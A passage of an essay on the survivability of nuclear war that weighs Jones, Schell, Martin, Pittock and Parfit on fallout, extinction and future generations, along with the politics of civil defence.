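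Jones was right that dirt protects against fallout. About 3.6 inches of packed earth halve the gamma rays, so three feet halve them ten times and let through roughly a thousandth. More would come in through the entrance, but someone in a shelter covered by three feet of earth could survive almost any fallout if they had food and water and stayed inside long enough.

He was wrong about "everyone". A covered hole would not save people close to an explosion, and millions of city dwellers would have had to leave home before they could dig one somewhere safer. In government simulations of an attack on American forces and the economy, 10 to 43 percent of the population died even when cities evacuated.

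Jones also warned that half the country would die without adequate protection, according to Truthdig, and predicted that recovery would take two to four years, according to Terrell (2021). Kahn's table gives recovery times that short only for wars that kill fewer than 10 million Americans. Jones's recovery forecast therefore depended on his prediction that shelters would save nearly everyone.

Jones's remarks embarrassed the Pentagon, which sent another official, Richard Perle, instead when a Senate subcommittee summoned Jones to explain them. But the remarks were consistent with the administration's policy. The Federal Emergency Management Agency had announced a $4.2 billion programme to plan the evacuation of more than 400 cities, according to the Alicia Patterson Foundation's *The Last Picture Show*. Officials also quoted the 80 percent survival figure, which was an assumption rather than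 a finding. Supporters of civil defence claimed that the Soviet Union had prepared to protect its people and that its leaders would therefore be less afraid of American retaliation. The London Review of Books' *Under the Staircase* dismisses such claims as wild assertions.

Senator Patrick Leahy told the agency's director in 1982 that its planning would delude the country "into thinking that somehow we can survive a nuclear war".

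### Schell's argument from the possibility of extinction

Jonathan Schell, an American journalist, published *The Fate of the Earth* in the same year. The world then had about 50,000 warheads with a total yield of some 20,000 megatons, about eight times the yield of the American and Russian arsenals today. Schell thought a full-scale war could cause extinction, chiefly by destroying the ozone layer, spreading fallout and damaging ecosystems in unpredictable ways. He was writing about the survival of the species, and he said that extinction was not certain and accepted that there were substantial reasons to think it unlikely.

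He argued that extinction would end every human purpose for all time, so the stake is infinite, and any fraction of infinity is still infinity. He concluded that people must morally treat the possibility of extinction, however small, as though it were a certainty.

If extinction is an infinite loss, a policy with a one in ten chance of causing it has the same expected loss as a policy with a one in a million chance, so there is no reason to prefer the safer one. By the same reasoning, disarmament would be unacceptable if it had any chance of leading to extinction. Treating the loss as enormous but finite avoids these problems, but it makes the odds matter again. Schell's case for urgent action can still hold, because even a small chance of an enormous loss may outweigh most other concerns.

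### Martin's critique

Brian Martin, a physicist at the Australian National University and an active member of the peace movement, estimated in *Critique of nuclear extinction* (1982) that a major nuclear war would directly kill 400 to 450 million people. Hunger and epidemics might kill several hundred million more, mostly in the countries under attack. About 4 billion people would survive, most of them physically unaffected.

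He traced one common belief to bad arithmetic. The Hiroshima bomb killed about 130,000 people with the explosive power of 13,000 tons of TNT, or ten people per ton. At that rate, 6,500 megatons would kill 65 billion people, more than 12 times the world's population at the time. Some claims of "overkill" rely on this reasoning. But a bomb a thousand times as powerful would not have killed a thousand times as many people at Hiroshima, because the city had only about 250,000 people.

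*The fate of extinction arguments* (Martin, 1983) examined Schell's evidence. Schell had calculated that 10,000 megatons exploding at ground level, with the fallout spread evenly over the United States, would expose every part of the country to 10,000 rads. Martin objected that a basement could cut the dose by a factor of ten or more, but this objection is weak on its own because 1,000 rads would still kill almost everyone. His stronger objections were that fallout would be uneven and that the Soviet Union had about 7,500 megatons, less than half of which was likely to reach America. Even if half of it exploded at ground level in America and the fallout spread evenly, the dose in a basement would be about 375 rads, close to the dose that kills half of those exposed (the LD50).

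Martin also argued that the threat to the ozone layer had shrunk. Only explosions larger than about a megaton put much nitrogen oxide into the stratosphere, and both countries were replacing large warheads with a larger number of small ones. But Schell had warned that scientists would probably discover further effects, and within two years they described nuclear winter. Smoke from burning cities now seems a greater danger to ozone than the explosions themselves.

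Martin wanted the peace movement to plan for what would follow a nuclear crisis or war. He feared that governments would declare emergencies and arrest dissidents, and that authoritarian rulers would prepare for the next war. If activists believed that nobody would survive, they would have no plans to resist any of this.

### Leaders' statements and the UN panel

After meeting in Geneva in November 1985, Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". They did not say how many people would survive, or whether either country would. A country could lose a nuclear war, or gain nothing from it, and most of its people could still survive. The statement is compatible with both Kahn's table and Schell's warning, which may help explain why leaders with very different views have repeated it.

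When Reagan and Gorbachev declared in 1985 that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", they needed to assume only that neither side could achieve anything worth the damage. They wanted to reassure each other and the public. In January 2022 the leaders of the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France reaffirmed the statement, adding that nuclear weapons should deter aggression and prevent war for as long as they exist. Russia invaded Ukraine seven weeks later, and President Putin soon put its nuclear forces on a special alert.

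Masao Tomonaga, a doctor from Nagasaki who survived the atomic bomb, became a deputy chair of the UN panel on the effects of nuclear war in September 2025. He told reporters that he hoped to influence nuclear states by showing scientifically that such a war would "annihilate the human race", according to The Nation Thailand's *UN Nuclear war panel launched with Hibakusha as deputy chair* (2025).

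Taken literally, this is a claim about species survival, and it goes well beyond Schell's. Most estimates put the chance of extinction after a large nuclear war at no more than a few percent. Tomonaga may have been speaking loosely, as the leaders whom Schell criticised did. But he was speaking at the panel's first meeting, about the result he hoped it would reach. The panel, which is to study physical effects and social consequences, might report that billions would die but humanity would survive. Governments that wanted to keep their weapons could then present that terrible finding as good news.

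Tomonaga wanted to persuade governments to abandon deterrence. Proof that a war would kill everyone would not be enough, because supporters of deterrence could reply that the worse a war would be, the less likely anyone is to start one. He also needs the premise that deterrence will eventually fail. If the chance of failure were 1 percent a year, the chance of at least one failure in a century would be about 63 percent. That premise would make a strong case for disarmament even if a war left billions alive.

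### Which disputes are only verbal

In *Verbal Disputes* (2011), the philosopher David Chalmers proposed a test for whether people disagree or are just using a word differently. They stop using the word and try to state their disagreement in other terms. The disagreement is real if they find a statement that one accepts and the other rejects, and only verbal if they find none.

Leahy called it a delusion to think "we can survive". This seems to conflict with the Office of Technology Assessment's earlier conclusion that some Americans would quite probably survive a large Soviet attack physically, and that even a few million people could sustain a reasonably modern economy under favourable circumstances. It was uncertain whether the economy would recover.

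The office's conclusion, restated without the word "survive", is that at least some Americans would be alive and that nobody knew whether the economy would recover. Leahy could have accepted both statements while believing that most Americans would die and that the country they knew would be gone, and nothing in his remark suggests he would have rejected either statement. He and the office probably meant different things by "survive" and did not disagree.

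The test gives a different result for Martin and his fellow Australian Barrie Pittock, a climate scientist. Martin (1984), in *Extinction politics*, wrote that nuclear winter seemed unlikely to significantly affect people nearer the equator, such as those in India. Pittock (1984), in *Comment on Brian Martin's "Extinction politics"*, replied that smoke would spread to the tropics within weeks and probably keep temperatures there below freezing for months. If both men stopped using "extinction" and "survivable", they would still disagree about how cold India would get and how many people there would die.

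Later models suggest that neither was right about the most severe war. With 150 Tg of soot in the stratosphere, lowlands near the equator would average about 15 °C, far above freezing, but India's food supply would fall by 65 percent. With 16 Tg, India would have as much food as before, which supports Martin. Their factual dispute therefore depends largely on how much soot reaches the stratosphere, which climate modellers still disagree about.

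Martin thought these technical points were secondary. In his reply to Pittock, *Extinction politics revisited*, he wrote that he needed to show only that nuclear war would not necessarily cause extinction, because the peace movement had to prepare for other outcomes. Pittock needed to show only that extinction was possible, because he thought the possibility made reliance on nuclear weapons unacceptable. Both claims can be true, so their remaining disagreement is about strategy and how much different outcomes matter.

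### Parfit's comparison

Derek Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99 percent of people and a war that kills everyone. The death tolls are fixed, so disagreement about how the three outcomes compare is about values. In a world of 8 billion people, a war that killed 99 percent would kill 7.92 billion, and killing everyone would add 80 million deaths. Someone who counts only the deaths of people now alive will think the step from peace to 99 percent is 99 times as bad as the step from 99 to 100 percent.

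Parfit judged the last step much worse because the lost future might be so long. He noted that the Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years, whereas civilisation is only a few thousand years old. For a utilitarian, who wants the greatest total happiness, the loss is all the happiness of later generations. People with other values might care more about lost achievements in science, art and morality.

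If each future life counts as much as a present one, killing the last 1 percent of people is worse than killing the first 99 percent when the survivors would have had more than 7.84 billion descendants. Even if their population stayed at 80 million, with 2 million births a year, they would have that many descendants in about 3,900 years. It would take 39,000 years if each future life counts a tenth as much, and no length of time would be enough if future lives count for nothing.

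Some philosophers think that preventing future lives harms nobody. Jan Narveson argued in 1973 that morality requires us to make people happy but doesn't require us to create more happy people. On this view, a nuclear war that killed 7.92 billion people would harm each of them, but not the people it prevented from being born.

Schell offered a case that tests this view. Suppose everyone agreed to have no more children. No one's life would be shortened, but humanity would die out. People who feel that this would be terrible must care about more than shortened lives. A defender of the view might answer that the last generation would suffer because they had nobody to care for them and no future to work for, but on that account the loss would be much smaller than Parfit thought.

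Another reply is that people who are dying now should take priority over people who might die in a war. Martin thought that poor countries could justifiably put hunger and exploitation ahead of nuclear war, since these were already killing millions. He also estimated that hunger and related diseases might have killed more people in the previous 50 to 100 years than a global nuclear war would. This argument could hold even if extinction were worse than any other outcome, because hunger is certain and nuclear war is not.

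Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber tested a similar choice in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), asking people to compare no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 percent of humanity and one that kills everyone. As Parfit had expected, most did not see extinction as uniquely bad when asked without further prompting, but more did when asked to consider the long-term consequences. This shows that many people do not think of future generations unless reminded, but it does not settle how much those generations should count.

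These values can lead to different policies. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance of a large war. The war would kill 5 billion of 8 billion people, with a 1 percent chance that it would kill everyone. A government can pay either for diplomacy that cuts the chance of war to 9 percent or for refuges that halve the chance of extinction if war comes.

| Policy | Present lives saved, on average | Fall in the chance of extinction |
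|---|---|---|
| Diplomacy | 50 million | 0.01 percentage points |
| Refuges | 1.5 million | 0.05 percentage points |

Two people could accept every number in the example and still disagree about what to do. One who puts present deaths first would choose diplomacy, which saves about 33 times as many lives, while one who agrees with Parfit might choose refuges, which reduce the risk of extinction five times as much.

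### Two political worries

Critics of people like Kahn and Jones worry that calling a nuclear war survivable makes leaders more willing to risk one. Kahn partly intended this, because he wanted American threats to be believable. It is hard to know whether such claims have ever changed a leader's decision. The danger would be greatest if a president acted on a survival figure as if it were a forecast, when it assumed a successful evacuation and nobody had left the cities.

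Kahn and Martin wanted very different policies, but both worried that talk of extinction makes people give up. A civil defence film from the period warned that the greatest danger was hopelessness, which could lead people to die when shelter would have saved them. Martin cited experiments in which strong warnings about smoking changed behaviour less than milder ones. He also thought activists dismissed civil defence partly because examining it seriously would undermine their belief in total annihilation.

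Pittock replied that most people already feel helpless, and that they will act only if they feel personally threatened and have some hope of success. Events in the 1980s partly support him. In June 1982, two months after Schell's book came out, about a million people marched in New York against nuclear weapons. Belief in extinction did not paralyse everyone, although the march cannot show how many people stayed at home because they thought protest was pointless.

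Martin also doubted that such warnings would change governments. The Australian government accepted in 1984 that a nuclear war might destroy the world, yet it continued to mine uranium and host American bases, and even used nuclear winter to justify keeping the bases. But Gorbachev said in 2000 that research on nuclear winter had been a great stimulus to act. His recollection is some evidence that governments can respond to such warnings, though it doesn't prove that the research caused the arms cuts of the late 1980s.

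Neither worry is a reason to misstate the evidence, and how serious they are depends on who is planning. New Zealand could store diesel and seeds for a nuclear winter without making war more likely, because it has no nuclear weapons. An American or Russian plan to protect the whole population could look to the other side like preparation for a first strike. But basic advice to stay indoors after an explosion would save lives without giving any leader a reason to think a large war was worth fighting.
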